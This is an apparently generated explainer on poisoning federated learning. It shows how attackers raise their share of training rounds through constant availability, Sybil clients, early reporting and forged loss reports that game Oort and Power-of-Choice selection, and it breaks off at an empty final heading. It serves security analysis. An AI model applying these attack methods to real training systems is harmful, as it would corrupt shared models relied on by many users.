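# Attackers who exploit client selection in federated learning: high availability and late-round poisoning

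## How federated learning chooses clients and combines their updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many people or organisations hold and do not hand over. In each round, a central server sends copies of the model to some of the data holders, called clients. Each of these clients trains its copy on its own data and returns only the resulting change, called an update. The server merges the updates into a new version of the model, and the next round begins. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced and named the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Google has since used it to train models for Gboard, its phone keyboard, and Apple and Meta have built their own production systems, according to Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) in *Federated Learning in Practice*.

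The server rarely asks every client to take part in a round. McMahan and colleagues had it pick a random fraction of clients each round, because adding more beyond a certain point improved training very little. The clients the server picks for a round are called the cohort, and the rule it uses to pick them is the selection policy. Only the cohort can change the model in that round, so the selection policy also determines which clients have a chance to damage it.

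### One round, from check-in to new model

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed public account of a working system. It describes the one Google ran on Android phones, which then had about ten million active devices a day. A round starts when phones that are ready connect to the server, and tens of thousands may do so within one time window. The server selects a cohort, typically of a few hundred phones, by reservoir sampling, which draws a uniform random sample from a stream whose length isn't known in advance. It tells the other phones when to try again.

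The selected phones download the current model and a plan that specifies what to compute, train on their local data, and upload their updates. On average, between 6% and 10% drop out because of computing errors, network failures or a change in the phone's condition. To allow for this, the server selects 130% of the phones it needs and closes the round once enough have reported. A selected phone therefore may not affect the model. In one group of phones, 75% of training sessions ended in an accepted upload. In another 22%, the phone finished training but reported after the round's reporting window had closed, so the server discarded its update. If too few phones report in time, the server abandons the round and leaves the model unchanged.

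Federated learning uses many short rounds. Training a next-word prediction model for Gboard, with about 1.4 million parameters, took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each over five days and used data from 1.5 million users.

### Federated averaging

To merge the updates, most servers use federated averaging, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe as the most widely used aggregation algorithm. It is a weighted mean in which a client with more training examples counts for more. Write $w_t$ for the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $R_t$ for the set of clients that report, $w_t^k$ for the parameters that client $k$ arrives at after local training, and $n_k$ for its number of examples. Then

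$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_{k \in R_t} n_k\,(w_t^k - w_t)}{\sum_{k \in R_t} n_k}.$$

Take a model with a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients:

| Client | Examples | Value after local training | Change | Examples × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.6 | +0.6 | +60 |
| B | 300 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −60 |
| C | 600 | 2.1 | +0.1 | +60 |

The products add up to 60. Dividing that by the total of 1,000 examples gives 0.06, so the parameter rises from 2.0 to 2.06. If C had dropped out, the remaining products would have added up to zero and the parameter would have stayed at 2.0.

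Suppose A is dishonest and reports a change of +10. The sum becomes 1,000 and the parameter jumps to 3.0, although A holds only a tenth of the data. The formula does not limit how far one client can pull the mean. Clients also report the example counts, so those offer no protection either.

### When a phone may take part

To avoid slowing phones down, draining their batteries or running up their owners' data bills, Google's software has Android start a training job only when the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. It aborts the job if any of these conditions lapses. Phones meet these conditions mostly at night. In one mainly American population, Bonawitz and colleagues observed four times as many participating devices at the daily peak as at the low point.

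A client's availability is the fraction of rounds in which it meets these conditions, and it varies widely between phones. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) uses a trace of 1,000 real devices, of which more than 60% were charging and on Wi-Fi for less than half the time. The conditions have hardly changed since 2019. *Towards Sustainable Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client Selection* (2026) still gives Wi-Fi and a power source as the typical requirements.

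Google, at least, has changed what a phone does once it meets these conditions. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, already in production for Gboard, in which each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. The rounds then run on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can decrypt the data only for programs published in advance. For a Japanese language model, the server collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, then trained for 3,000 rounds with cohorts of 6,500, using all the uploads evenly. A phone that stays on its charger day and night gains no extra turns under this design, whereas in the older one, phones that were available more often were more likely to be selected. Attackers also have fewer options, because the server computes the updates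 and a compromised phone can only supply bad data.

### Hospitals and banks

A consortium of hospitals faces few of these difficulties. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls federated learning between organisations "cross-silo" and the version for phones "cross-device", and gives typical figures for both.

| | Phones | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
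| Clients in total | a million to ten billion | 2 to 100 |
| Availability | a fraction at any one time, varying with the hour | almost always |
| Drop-outs in a round | 5% or more | few |
| Server can address a particular client | no | yes |
| Rounds in which one client takes part | probably one per model | possibly all |

With so few clients, the server has little reason to select among them. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which every organisation trains in every round and the next round starts only when all the updates are in. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* describes a tumour-mapping project that worked this way with 71 sites on six continents. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* describes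 a much smaller network that did the same, in which eight German university hospitals trained a model for heart scans in parallel over 20 rounds. A malicious hospital could still send bad updates, but it could not take part in more rounds by being online more than the others.

The last row of the table matters for phones because designers of cross-device systems commonly assume a fresh sample of clients in each round, so that no single phone has much influence on the finished model. An attacker whose phones keep returning breaks that assumption.

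### Random, scored and record-based selection

When the server does choose the clients, it usually follows one of three kinds of policy. Random selection gives every eligible client the same chance. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) gives this chance as $M/N$ per round, for $N$ clients and $M$ places. On phones, $N$ is in practice the number of clients connected at that moment. Random selection is simple and requires nothing from the clients, but it wastes time on slow devices and on data the model has already learned from.

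Scored selection is meant to avoid the waste. Each client calculates a value from its own circumstances and reports it to the server, which uses these values to choose the cohort. In FedCS, for instance, clients report how long they would need for training, and the server excludes those above a limit. *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Gouissem, Chkirbene and Hamila, 2023) also describes Power-of-Choice, which favours clients on whose data the model currently performs poorly, and Oort, which weighs the value of the data against the speed of the device. Németh and colleagues cite a result in which FedCS halved the time needed to reach a given accuracy. However, a client can misreport its value to get selected.

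Record-based selection relies on what clients did in earlier rounds. One such policy, UCB-CS, treats selection as a multi-armed bandit problem. The server mostly chooses clients that have proved useful but occasionally tries others in case they are better. Other policies use the record for security and exclude clients whose past updates looked harmful. Both approaches require the server to recognise returning clients. This is easy with hospitals, but phones took part anonymously in Google's 2019 system, which leaves much less to build a record on.

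### What a dishonest client can do

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through bad training data or altered updates. Researchers classify attacks by method and by aim, and the two classifications overlap.

In label flipping, the attacker relabels local training examples of one class, the source class, as another, and then lets the training software run normally. In an example from *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), compromised clients label their pictures of aeroplanes as birds, so the finished model tends to classify aeroplanes as birds. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or have access to its code.

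Altering the update directly requires more control over the client's software but gives the attacker more power. The attacker can reverse the update's sign, which pushes the model in the opposite direction from the one the client's data supports, or multiply the update until it outweighs everyone else's, as A did in the example above. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes a version in which the attacker chooses the multiplier so that their own model replaces the shared one after averaging.

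An attacker can use either method to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. For example, a driving system might classify stop signs correctly unless they have a particular sticker, in which case it classifies them as speed-limit signs. An untargeted attack is cruder and aims to lower the model's accuracy on all kinds of inputs.

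The appropriate metric depends on the attacker's aim. Overall accuracy is a good measure of an untargeted attack, but it hardly reflects a backdoor because ordinary test data contain no triggers. For backdoors, researchers report the attack success rate, the percentage of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For label flipping, they report source-class recall, the percentage of test examples of the attacked class that the model still labels correctly. In a test with ten equally common classes, recall for one class could fall from 80% to zero while overall accuracy fell by only eight percentage points.

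### Robust and secure aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces the weighted mean with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. A median takes the middle value of each parameter, a trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, and norm bounding scales down any update above a set size. If A reports +10 in the three-client example above, the weighted mean change is +1.0, while the median is +0.1.

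Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method in which clients upload masked updates and then reveal just enough secret information for the server to unmask the total. It protects clients from a server that might inspect their individual updates, but it also hides poisoned updates. Because the server can recover only the sum, it cannot combine the updates by taking their median.

### The attacker

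The attacker considered here controls a minority of the clients. Tolpegin and colleagues list three ways to gain that control: adding new devices, compromising other people's devices, or bribing their owners. The server is honest, meaning that it follows its own rules and does not collude with the attacker. The attacker cannot access or change other clients' data or software, but does decide when its own clients are available and in which rounds they misbehave. For example, a compromised phone may stay available on a charger for a week, train normally for most of that time, and send its first poisoned update near the end.

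Google's 2019 system had one defense against such clients, Android's remote attestation, which checks that a genuine device is running the genuine application. This makes it harder to fake phones in software, but Bonawitz and colleagues concede that it does not stop someone from steering a model with a farm of real, unmodified phones.

Researchers disagree about how large a minority of clients an attacker could plausibly control. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) object that leading attack papers assume attackers control up to 25% of clients, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard with a billion installations. They consider 0.1% realistic for poisoned data and 0.01% for altered updates. With plain averaging, poisoned data at that level lowered accuracy on a handwriting task from 83.4% to 81.4%, and altered updates lowered it to 73.4%.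 With robust aggregation, even attackers controlling 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. These experiments cover only untargeted attacks, so they do not show how well a backdoor or a flipped class would work.

Their percentages are also population shares, meaning fractions of all registered clients. The attacker's influence on the model depends instead on its effective share, the expected fraction of places in a cohort that its clients fill. The two shares are equal only if the server chooses the attacker's clients at the same average rate as other clients.

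## How staying available wins more places in each round

An attacker's share of the places in a round exceeds its share of all clients as soon as its clients are online more than everyone else's. This happens even if the server picks clients at random, because it picks only from those that are connected. Wang, Fan and colleagues explain in *FedGS* that choosing clients without checking whether they are active leads to unbounded waiting times and poor response rates, so newer methods choose only among active ones. In the long run, this can bias the model towards the data of clients with high availability. Wang and colleagues treat the bias as a problem among honest clients, but an attacker can exploit it by keeping its devices plugged in.

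### From population share to effective share

Let $N$ be the number of registered clients and $f$ the attacker's population share. Let $a_m$ be the availability of the malicious clients and $a_h$ that of the honest ones. In an average round, $f a_m N$ malicious and $(1-f)\,a_h N$ honest clients are available. A uniform draw gives each of them the same chance, so the attacker's effective share $p$ equals its fraction of this pool:

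$$p = \frac{f a_m}{f a_m + (1-f)\,a_h}.$$

Suppose the attacker controls 100 of 1,000 clients and keeps them all connected, so $f$ is 10% and $a_m$ is 1. If honest clients are available a quarter of the time, 225 of the 900 are connected in a typical round, and the attacker's clients make up 31% of the pool of 325. If honest clients are available only a tenth of the time, 90 are connected, and the attacker's clients make up about 53% of the pool of 190.

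Only the availability ratio, $r = a_m/a_h$, matters for this result. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = r\,\frac{f}{1-f},$$

so staying online multiplies the attacker's odds of filling a place by $r$. For a small attacker this is nearly the same as multiplying the share itself. With a ratio of 4, a population share of 1% becomes an effective share of 3.9%. To fill more than half the places, the attacker needs a ratio above $(1-f)/f$, which is 9 for an attacker with 10% of clients and 99 for one with 1%.

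The attacker would keep this advantage if the server instead invited clients from the whole register, whether or not they were connected. If the server invites 100 of the 1,000 clients in the example, about ten belong to the attacker and all ten respond, but only 22 or 23 of the 90 honest clients do. The attacker again supplies 31% of the responses.

Su, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Federated Learning in the Presence of Adversarial Client Unavailability*, analyse this kind of selection bias mathematically. In their model, the server samples clients uniformly, then an adversary silences some of them, up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the sampled data on average. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\epsilon(G^2+\sigma^2)$, where $G$ measures how much the clients' data differ and $\sigma$ measures the noise in their updates. More rounds of training do not remove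 this error. The adversary never sends a bad update, so the harm comes only from the absence of honest clients.

A larger effective share also weakens defences that depend on knowing how many updates are malicious. One is the trimmed mean, which *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes as discarding as many values at each end as there are malicious clients in the round. In the example, a server that relied on the population share would prepare for ten malicious updates in a cohort of 100 and receive about 31.

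Whether the attacker has any advantage depends on how it obtained its clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that dropouts affect honest and compromised clients equally, and conclude that dropouts do not change how well a system resists poisoning. In the formula, their assumption means $a_m = a_h$, so $p = f$. The assumption is reasonable for malware on other people's phones, because the owners still carry them around and unplug them. It does not fit phones that the attacker owns and leaves on chargers. Malware with full control of a phone might also gain an advantage by faking the check for whether the phone is idle and charging, which Android runs on the phone itself in Google's 2019 system.

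### Why honest clients are missing

*Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (Garg, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares production traces from several systems, including Google's and LinkedIn's, and reports mean availabilities from as low as 15% to roughly 50%. In such populations, an attacker's always-available clients would be available between 2 and about 7 times as often as the average client. The low figures come largely from the rules on Wi-Fi, battery level and idleness. In MobiPerf, a trace of phone activity that researchers often replay in simulations, strict rules can leave as few as 22% of devices eligible.

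The pool of available clients shrinks and grows with the daily charging cycle. Garg and colleagues mention fivefold swings within a day, compared with fourfold for Google. An attacker that is always connected gains most when the pool is small. Suppose 40% of honest clients are available at night and 10% by day, and the attacker controls 10% of all clients. Its effective share is 22% at night and 53% by day. If equal numbers of rounds run in each period, the average is 37%, higher than the 31% the formula gives for the mean honest availability of 25%. But Google's system completed fewer rounds when fewer phones were available, which reduces the attacker's gain from those hours.

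Kairouz and colleagues point out in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that an honest phone that connects only at the busiest time has a tiny chance of selection because it competes with so many others. They also note that if a phone connects only at the quietest time, there may be too few other phones for a round to start. A phone that is online day and night is eligible for any round that takes place.

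Many phones are also available only briefly. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* examines a week-long trace of more than 136,000 users of a federated learning application, in which 70% of clients were available for at most ten minutes and half for at most five. Google reported rounds of two to three minutes for its keyboard model, so five minutes is enough for one or two rounds. Bonawitz and colleagues also note that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection, so their phones may hardly ever qualify.

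Google's system controlled traffic by suggesting to each phone when it should reconnect, which also reduced the advantage of staying online. For large populations, the server spread these times out at random and asked phones to connect only as often as the scheduled training required. A phone that complied could not be in the pool for every round, however long it stayed on its charger. Bonawitz and colleagues write that the phone tries to follow the suggestion, so it would have restrained altered software only if the server also turned away phones that returned early.

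### The advantage of reporting first

Google's server invites 130 phones for every 100 updates it needs and ignores latecomers, so a selected phone's update may not count. In the example with an effective share of 31%, about 40 of the 130 invited phones belong to the attacker. If all 40 are among the first 100 to report, the attacker supplies 40% of the updates that enter the model. Reporting early can multiply the attacker's share by at most 1.3. The limit appears similar in Google's logs, where 75% of training sessions ended in an accepted upload. At that rate, a phone that always reported in time would get about a third more updates accepted than an average phone selected equally often.

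Garg and colleagues show that training times on phones range from 2 to 120 seconds, depending on hardware, data and network conditions. Honest phones also drop out, more often during the day, because people pick them up and end the idle state that training requires. A dedicated device on a stable connection avoids these interruptions.

An attacker who alters updates directly can finish even faster by skipping training. Mozaffari and colleagues describe an attack called MPAF, in which each malicious client subtracts the current model from a randomly initialised one and multiplies the difference by a large number. This takes far less computation than training on local data. In label flipping, the compromised client still trains in the normal way, so the attacker would need faster hardware to finish early.

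The server can reduce this advantage by changing when it closes the round. Kairouz and colleagues mention that it could wait for slower clients, possibly up to a maximum time, instead of stopping at a fixed number of updates. Speed then matters less, but phones that have dropped out are still missing and every round takes longer.

### Speed in semi-asynchronous training

Semi-asynchronous training can considerably increase the reward for speed. The server collects updates as they arrive and merges them at regular intervals or whenever it has a certain number, without waiting for slower clients. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker in such a system who can produce poisoned models faster than the fastest honest client can train. The attacker's clients therefore contribute to every merge. After each merge, the server sends the new model to the clients that contributed,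 so they can start again at once.

Suppose such an attacker controls 20% of the clients, and each honest client takes three intervals to finish its training. The attacker's clients contribute to every merge and the honest ones to every third, which has the same effect as an availability ratio of 3, so the attacker supplies 43% of the updates. Many of these systems also give less weight to updates based on old versions of the model. If the weight is inversely proportional to the number of versions that have passed, each honest update in this example counts a third as much as a malicious one, and the attacker's share of the total weight rises to 69%.

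This effect depends on the system's design. In the asynchronous system that Garg and colleagues describe, the server keeps a fixed number of clients training and fills each open place with a randomly chosen available client. A fast client gives up its place sooner, but it is no more likely than other available clients to be chosen for the next one.

Fully asynchronous training, in which the server changes the model after every update, can favour fast clients even more. Pang and colleagues argue that semi-asynchronous training, which merges several updates at a time, narrows the gap in participation between fast and slow clients. In a trial with 60 clients, they compromised the slowest 20% and found that both label flipping and reversing the sign of updates did more damage in the semi-asynchronous system than in the fully asynchronous one. This supports their point about slow attackers, but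 the trial does not measure how much a fast attacker gains.

### The ceiling set by the number of devices

An attacker with five devices can fill at most five places in a round, which is half of a cohort of ten but only 5% of a cohort of 100. It usually fills well under five. Suppose five always-connected devices belong to a population of 100 clients, and 24 of the 95 honest clients are online. The attacker's effective share is 17%, so it fills fewer than two places in a cohort of ten on average. The server chooses all five of its devices in only about one round in 470.

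Drawing a larger cohort from the same pool lowers the attacker's maximum share of places but doesn't change the average share. The average falls only if the server has to wait for more honest clients to connect before it can fill the cohort. With 29 clients online and 100 places to fill, for example, the server would have to wait for every client, and the attacker would end up with exactly 5% of the places.

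Large populations dilute a small attacker much more. Suppose 10,000 phones are connected, about the most that Bonawitz and colleagues observed taking part at one time. An attacker with five of those phones controls 0.05% of them and, if each cohort has 300 phones, would have one in roughly every seventh round. It has little power in any single round, but over 3,000 rounds each of its phones would take part about 90 times if they all stayed in the pool throughout.

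### Sybil clients

The ceiling applies to client identities, and one machine can supply many of them. Mozaffari and colleagues note that an attacker can run several Android emulators on one computer, each posing as a separate phone. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh distinguish Sybil clients that join and stay, called remainers, from those that leave and rejoin. Of the two, remainers benefit from high availability. Fung and colleagues assume that the system does not verify accounts or devices, or that the attacker can get around the checks.

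Where that assumption holds, Sybil clients are cheap. Mozaffari and colleagues estimate the cost of controlling 10% of the clients in a system that starts with 1,000. They assume a hijacked device costs $1 and only one in 100 runs the target application and holds real data. Adding 112 fake clients then costs $112, whereas compromising 100 real clients costs $10,000, because the attacker must buy 10,000 devices to find them.

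These figures assume that the server draws from all clients at random. If the 1,000 honest clients are available only a quarter of the time and the fake ones are always available, 28 fake clients are enough for an effective share of 10%. The advantage disappears if the honest clients are always available too, as traffic cameras and Wi-Fi routers usually are.

Fake clients do less damage per place because they have no real data from which to construct a convincing update. Mozaffari and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 25 clients per round and a median as the aggregation rule. With 20% of clients malicious, fake clients lowered the model's accuracy to 32.8%, and compromised ones to 10.6%. In a mixed attack, the attacker compromised five real clients, trained an image generator on their data, and gave the generated images to 244 fake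 clients. This lowered accuracy to 11.5% and cost $500, compared with $20,000 for compromised clients alone.

Such attacks are harder to carry out against large companies. Mozaffari and colleagues consider Gboard and Apple's Siri well protected against fake clients and see more risk in applications built on third-party software. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude Sybil clients from their analysis because they think a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before deploying federated learning.

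### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues base their low estimates for compromised phones on cost. They put the price of a physical phone at about $25, so 0.1% of a keyboard's billion installations would cost $25 million. The attacker would also have to avoid anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an application that changes often. Those engineers could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the application's developer could perhaps compromise a double-digit percentage of installations, but would probably also control the server and so be a different kind of attacker.

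This argument is strongest for very large systems, since the cost depends on the number of phones and not on the percentage of clients they make up. In a system with 10,000 clients, ten phones make up 0.1% and cost $250.

Later work often uses higher figures. Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, treats 1% as realistic for most systems. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) sets the practical limit at 5%, and *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) uses 1% to 10%. These are judgements about what is plausible, not counts of compromised clients in real systems. The table gives the effective share for each figure if the attacker's clients were always available.

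| Population share | Considered realistic by | Honest availability 50% | 25% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Shejwalkar and colleagues, for altered updates | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | Shejwalkar and colleagues, for poisoned data | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 1% | Neves | 2.0% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 5% | *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, as the upper limit | 9.5% | 17% | 26% |
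| 10% | *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, as the upper limit | 18% | 31% | 43% |

Staying available can give attackers a quarter or more of the places in each round if they control 5% or 10% of clients, but they would still get under 1% if the lowest estimates of the share they control are right.

Controlling a large share of clients does not guarantee a successful attack. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* tested poisoned data meant to lower overall accuracy. With 40% of clients malicious and each poisoning a quarter of its examples, accuracy fell by only 0.81% for detecting spam messages and 1.21% for detecting Android malware. Backdoors may need far fewer places. Neves found that an attacker with 0.1% of the clients could insert one if the attack continued for enough rounds.

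### Experiments that give the attacker a place in every round

Many studies of poisoning do not model client selection. *FedNIA* (2025), a defence against poisoned data, has every client take part in every round for simplicity, and *FLAegis* (2025) assumes attacks in every training round. Neves calls an attacker "persistent" if at least one of its clients acts maliciously in each round of the attack. If the server selects only some clients, a persistent attacker must have compromised enough of them for at least one to be chosen every time. Neves also tests a "random" attacker, whose clients act only when the server happens to select them.

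In *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (2023), attacks on CIFAR-10 did less damage when the server drew ten updates at random per round, because the attackers could not poison the model continuously. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 clients, with the server drawing 1% at random each round, and found that the damage grew as the malicious fraction rose from 1% to 30%. Tolpegin and colleagues varied the attacker's availability directly in 2020.

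*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* shows that the usual assumption requires an attacker to control many clients. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control 71 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four places. High availability lowers this number, but it remains large. If the attacker's clients are always online and honest clients are online a quarter of the time, the attacker needs about 38 clients to make up the same 71% of the available pool.

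A single place per round is much easier to get. With ten places and an availability ratio of 4, an attacker with 10% of the clients has at least one place in 97% of rounds, compared with 65% if all clients were equally available. This is close to the persistent attacker that many papers assume. For an attacker with 1% of the clients, the figure rises from 10% to 33%. An experiment that places one of this attacker's clients in every round therefore still lets it take part in about three times as many rounds as it would at this availability ratio.

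## How attackers forge the signals that scored selection relies on

Under random selection, staying available gets an attacker more places in the cohort, but only in proportion to its share of the available clients. Scored selection has no such limit. If the server takes the 100 clients with the highest scores, an attacker with 100 clients that all report top scores fills the whole cohort, whether 1,000 or a million other clients are available. Németh and colleagues warn that client selection "opens a new vulnerability" because malicious clients can change their behaviour or data to look more appealing.

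How hard this is depends on where the server gets the values that make up the score.

| Value | Source | What the server can check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on local data | client | almost nothing, because the data stay with the client |
| Number and classes of examples | client | almost nothing, for the same reason |
| Predicted training time | client | whether the update arrives when promised |
| Measured training time | server | the time itself, though a client can reply late on purpose or skip training |
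| Radio channel quality | client, in many wireless designs | part of it, by measuring the signal |
| Contribution to the model | server, from the client's update | the calculation, but the client decides what to send |

In all these cases the server is honest and the client lies. *DIST-FL* (2026) covers the opposite situation, in which the server's host manipulates the selection. In one of its examples, the host leaves out the 25 clients that have pictures of trucks, and the model becomes bad at recognising trucks. *Lotto* (2024) also protects random and scored selection against dishonest servers.

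### Loss and speed in Oort

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Oort*, introduced the selection policy of that name. In their simulations, it reached a target accuracy between 1.2 and 14.1 times faster than random selection. Oort gives client $i$ the utility

$$\text{Util}(i) = |B_i|\sqrt{\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{k \in B_i}\text{Loss}(k)^2}\;\times\;\left(\frac{T}{t_i}\right)^{\mathbb{1}(T<t_i)\,\times\,\alpha}.$$

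$B_i$ is the client's set of training examples, and $|B_i|$ is the number of examples in it. The loss of an example measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct answer. The square root is a kind of average loss that gives large losses extra weight. A client therefore scores highly if it has many examples and the model does poorly on them.

The last factor penalises slow clients. $T$ is the server's preferred length for a round, and $t_i$ is the time the client needs. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(T<t_i)$ equals 1 if the client takes longer than $T$ and 0 otherwise, so a client that finishes in time keeps its full utility but gets no bonus for finishing early. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how harsh the penalty is, and Lai and colleagues set it to 2.

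The server measures $t_i$ in earlier rounds, but the client calculates the loss and reports it. Suppose the server prefers rounds of 60 seconds, uses $\alpha = 2$ and picks two of five clients:

| Client | Examples | Average loss | Time | Speed factor | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.0 | 50 s | 1 | 200 |
| B | 200 | 1.5 | 120 s | 0.25 | 75 |
| C | 150 | 1.0 | 40 s | 1 | 150 |
| D | 80 | 1.5 | 60 s | 1 | 120 |
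| E | 100 | 0.5 | 30 s | 1 | 50 |

A and C have the highest utility, so they get the places, and E comes last. If E reports an average loss of 2.5 instead of 0.5, its utility rises to 250, which moves it to the top and pushes C out. Claiming 500 examples instead of 100 would have the same effect.

A client that flips labels can raise its rank without reporting anything false. Suppose the model gives each aeroplane picture a 90% probability of being an aeroplane and a 2% probability of being a bird. The usual loss for such tasks is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled class, which is 0.11 for the true label and 3.9 for "bird". If a client relabels a tenth of its aeroplane pictures as birds, its average loss on its aeroplane pictures, as Oort calculates it, is nearly twelve times that of an honest client. The gap widens as the model improves and honest losses fall, at least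 until the model starts to learn the false labels.

The server cannot reject every client with a high loss, because honest clients with rare data also have high losses, and the score is meant to find them.

### Oort's safeguards

Lai and colleagues anticipated that some clients might deliberately report false losses. One of their safeguards caps participation. In their experiments, Oort stopped favouring a client once it had chosen it more than ten times. This limits how many places each identity can win, but not when it wins them. An attacker with 20 clients could get about 200 places, a tiny fraction of those in a long training run. If all 200 fell in the last ten rounds, with 100 clients per round, they would make up a fifth of the places in those rounds. The attacker would find this hard to arrange in full, because Oort has no loss on record for a client until it has taken part, so each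 of the 20 would first have to be chosen as a newcomer.

Oort reserves places for newcomers and favors fast devices among them when it can infer their speed. Newcomers get 90% of the places at first, and their share shrinks by 2% per round until it reaches 20% after about 75 rounds. A forged loss therefore helps an attacker little early in training, but later it can help the attacker compete for 80% of the places.

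Oort also clips extreme utility scores, for example at the 95th percentile. A client that reports an absurdly high loss then scores no higher than the rest of the top 5%, but that can still be enough to get it selected. Among 1,000 scored clients, it would tie with about 50 others, and a server choosing 80 by score would have room for all of them.

Finally, Oort draws clients at random from those scoring above a threshold, with higher utilities giving better odds. The threshold is 95% of the score of the last client that would get in on rank alone. If 160 clients pass it for 80 places, a dishonest client has a slightly better than even chance of getting in. In the five-client example, only A and E pass, so both still get in. The protection depends on how many honest clients have scores close to the threshold.

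Lai and colleagues tested Oort's robustness by randomly changing labels on some clients, which gave those clients artificially high utilities. Oort still outperformed random selection at every level of corruption, which is good evidence that careless labelling does not cancel its benefits. But random errors tend to push the model in many directions, while an attacker's clients would all push it in the same one, so we can infer little from this test about a coordinated attack.

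Forged losses also look difficult to detect. Oort lets clients protect their privacy by adding random noise to the loss they report, and in one test it kept its advantage even when the noise had a standard deviation five times the average true value. A server that accepts this much noise can hardly treat an implausible loss as proof that a client is lying.

The server could rely less on reported losses by giving some weight to a value it records itself. Oort can do this with a term that favours clients that have done little work so far. A dishonest client would then lose priority each time it took part, although Lai and colleagues intended the term for fairness and did not test it against an attacker. With a quarter of the weight on this term, training an image classifier to the target accuracy took 6.1 hours instead of 5.8, and final accuracy fell from 64.2% to 62.4%. With half the weight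 on it, training took 13.1 hours, still far less than the 36.3 hours under random selection.

### Choosing the clients with the highest loss

Power-of-Choice relies only on the reported loss. As *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2020) describes it, the server first draws a random set of candidates and sends them the current model. Each candidate calculates and reports its loss, and the server picks those reporting the highest losses.

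The random draw limits what a dishonest client can gain. If the server draws $d$ candidates for $m$ places, a client that always reports the highest loss is selected whenever it is a candidate, which multiplies its chances by $d/m$. Suppose an attacker controls 10% of the clients and the server draws 30 candidates for ten places. On average, three candidates belong to the attacker and all three are selected, which gives it 30% of the places. High availability increases the effect of forged losses. If the attacker's clients are also four times as available as honest ones, they make up 31% of the pool and fill between eight and nine of the ten places on average.

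*Bandit-based Communication-Efficient Client Selection Strategies for Federated Learning* (2020) describes a version of Power-of-Choice that skips the extra round of messages. The server instead uses the loss each client reported when it was last selected, so one exaggerated report stays on file until the server selects that client again.

In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, Assumpcao and Villas (2025) tested Power-of-Choice with 12 clients, one of which sent random noise instead of real updates. The attack completely disrupted training under both Power-of-Choice and random selection. The attacker did not forge its loss, so the experiment shows only that Power-of-Choice does not protect against poisoning.

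Assumpcao and Villas's own defence also relies on reported losses. The server averages the candidates' losses to judge the previous round. If the average has risen by more than a quarter, the server discards that round and lowers the reputation of every client that trained in it. With nine candidates, as in their experiments, one candidate can trigger this by reporting more than 3.25 times the usual loss. A dishonest client could undo good rounds and get honest clients penalised. They tested noise and reversed updates, but not false losses.

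Other policies select clients by the mix of classes in their data. In *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies* (Düsing and Cimiano, 2025), the server chooses ten clients at random, then adds up to five that bring the cohort's mix closest to a target, such as equal numbers of every class. When clients' data differed most, this raised a digit classifier's score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.50 to 0.78. Each client calculates its own distance from the target, and secure aggregation hides the underlying figures, so the server cannot detect a false distance. But the harm is limited because false distances can win only the five scored places.

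### Forged radio reports

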